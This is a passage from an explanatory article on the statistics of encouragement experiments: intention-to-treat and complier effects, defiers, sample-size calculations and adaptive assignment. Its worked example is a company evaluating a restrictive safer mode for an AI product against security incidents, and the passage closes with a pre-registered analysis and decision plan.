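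Suppose the company requires the mode for a random group and leaves it in the menu for everyone else. As before, assume never-takers would gain 1 point. The incident rate is 4.85% in the first group and 5.9% in the second, so the ITT is −1.05 points. This is the effect of requiring the mode for everyone, for which the prompt experiment gave only a range. Dividing by the first stage of 85 points gives −1.24 points, the average effect on users who would otherwise leave the mode off. A third group with no access to the mode would have a rate of 7.2%, and comparing it with the first group would give the ATE of −2.35 points.

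If users can switch the mode off, the experiment measures the effect of a new default. Suppose a quarter of all users switch it off, and all of them were never-takers in the prompt experiment. Uptake is then 75%, the first stage is 60 points, the ITT is −0.8 and the Wald ratio is −1.33. The default creates no defiers in this example, but the company can't be sure of that. Defiers can make up at most 15% of users, the share who turn the mode on by themselves. If the mode's effects on compliers and defiers differed by 10 points, defiers could move the Wald ratio at most 2.5 points away from the complier effect, compared with 10 points under prompt A.

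The ITT estimate is reliable only if the company has complete data. Some users may leave the product when they lose live browsing, and dropping them from the analysis would mean the groups were no longer comparable. Others may move risky work to an unprotected product, where the company can't count incidents.

Because this mode is so restrictive, the company could remove the right to switch it off only for a short period and only among people who have agreed to take part.

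### How many users the experiment needs

In the original safer-mode example, the first stage is 20 points, so the mode's 3-point effect on compliers becomes an ITT of only 0.6 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect one fifth as large takes 25 times as many users.

For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

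Users per group = 15.7 × variance of the outcome / (First stage × effect of the setting)²

With an incident rate of 5.6%, the variance is about 0.053. The table gives the number of users needed to detect an effect of 3 points.

| First stage | Example | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | Company assigns the mode, and nobody can change it | 920 |
| 60 points | Mode on by default, with an opt-out | 2,600 |
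| 20 points | Original prompt | 23,000 |
| 8 points | Contrast between prompts A and B | 144,000 |
| 0.5 points | Prompt that raises uptake from 1% to 1.5% | 37 million |

The effect won't be the same in every row, because a default reaches many users who gain little from the mode. If the default's effect is the −1.33 points calculated above, it would need about 13,000 users per group, which is still fewer than the original prompt would need.

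The formula also assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups. Bansak (2016), in *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects*, warns that common shortcuts of this kind can be unreliable because they require unknown variances or unrealistic assumptions. Bansak's alternative gives bounds on the chance of detecting an effect and needs only the first stage in addition to the usual inputs.

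### What adaptive assignment can save

An adaptive experiment changes the chance of an offer as results come in. Oprescu, Cho and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance*, derive the share of offers that gives the most precise estimate. It depends on how noisy outcomes are in each half, after subtracting the part that uptake explains:

Best share of offers = noise with the offer / (noise with the offer + noise without it)

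If the noise, measured by the standard deviation, is twice as large in one group, that group should have two thirds of the users, which reduces the required sample by 10% compared with an equal split. In the original safer-mode example, the noise is almost equal, so the best share is about 49% and reduces the required sample by less than 0.1%.

Adaptive assignment is unlikely to reduce the required sample much when uptake is low, which is when the experiment needs the most users. The offered half then consists mostly of people without the setting, so its outcomes are about as noisy as those in the other half. In an illustration by Oprescu and colleagues, the best share of users to offer the setting moves back toward one half as uptake falls.

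More complicated rules can't overcome this limit. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proves that the best precision an adaptive design can reach is the same as for an ordinary experiment with the same average chances of assignment. It also shows that a design that updates these chances in batches can approach the limit, so a company doesn't have to adjust them after every user.

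Stopping early could save more. Oprescu and colleagues provide confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples however often the company checks the results. But to estimate the ATE, their method assumes that, among users with the same recorded traits, the effect is unrelated to whether the offer changes their uptake. This assumption is doubtful for a safety setting that people seek out because they expect to need it.

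Finding a better prompt could reduce the required sample the most, because doubling the first stage cuts it by three quarters. The company should choose the prompt in a separate pilot, since changing it partway through would change who the compliers are. It also shouldn't use an algorithm that simply favors the prompt with the best outcomes. In a simulation from *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (Zhao, Jun and colleagues, 2024), level 1 was the best of six membership levels, but encouraging people to choose level 6 gave the best average result. A standard algorithm often concentrated on level 6 and collected too little data to identify level 1 as the best. The paper's method avoids this problem but assumes that each level has the same effect on everyone.

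### An analysis plan for the safer mode

Suppose the company has 300,000 users and must decide whether to keep its prompt, withdraw it, or turn the mode on by default. It randomly assigns 100,000 users to each of three groups. The first has the mode in the menu, the second also gets the prompt, and the third has the mode on by default but can switch it off. Before the trial, the company publishes the following plan.

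Among a user's chats that involve web pages, files or outside services, uptake is the share with the mode on. Counting any use as uptake would make it 100% in the default group, because everyone there starts with the mode on. Profiles, tests and sensitivity ranges need a yes-or-no measure, so for those a user counts as having the mode on if the share is at least half. For users with no such chats, uptake is the account setting at the end of the month.

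The main results are the two intention-to-treat effects, which compare the prompt group and the default group separately with the menu group. The complier effects are secondary. The outcome is a security incident within a month, which the company detects in the same way whether the mode is on or off. Users who leave the product stay in the analysis, and the company surveys them about incidents. With groups of this size, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points.

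**Complier traits.** The company applies kappa weights to records from before the trial to estimate what share of each offer's compliers are high-risk, what share are on a paid plan and what share were victims of an earlier incident. If high-risk users are less common among compliers than among all users, the company won't use the complier effect to judge what the mode does for high-risk users.

The company tests whether either offer lowers uptake in any of ten groups that it names in advance. At the usual 5% level, ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so it uses 0.5% for each. It also tests whether the outcome data imply a negative number of compliers for any outcome. The company always reports a range for each offer's complier effect, and adds a single estimate only if that offer passes every test.

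To calculate the sensitivity range, the company allows for up to 5% defiers and assumes the mode changes their incident rate by at most 10 points in either direction. In the running example, this gives a complier effect between −2 and +3 points for the prompt, and between −2 and −0.5 points for the default. Sampling error widens the default's range to about −2.3 to −0.2. The default's estimate keeps its sign until defiers reach 8% of users, while the prompt's keeps its sign only until they reach 1%.

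The company judges that a new default would justify its inconvenience if it prevented three incidents a month per thousand users, and that a prompt must prevent at least two. The last column applies these rules to the running example.

| Decision | Result that would trigger it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the mode on by default | Whole 95% interval for the default's ITT is below −0.3 points | −1.0 to −0.6, so yes |
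| Stop sending the prompt | Whole 95% interval for the prompt's ITT is above −0.2 points | −0.1 to +0.3, so yes |
| Withdraw the mode | Sensitivity ranges for both offers are entirely above zero | Neither is, so no |
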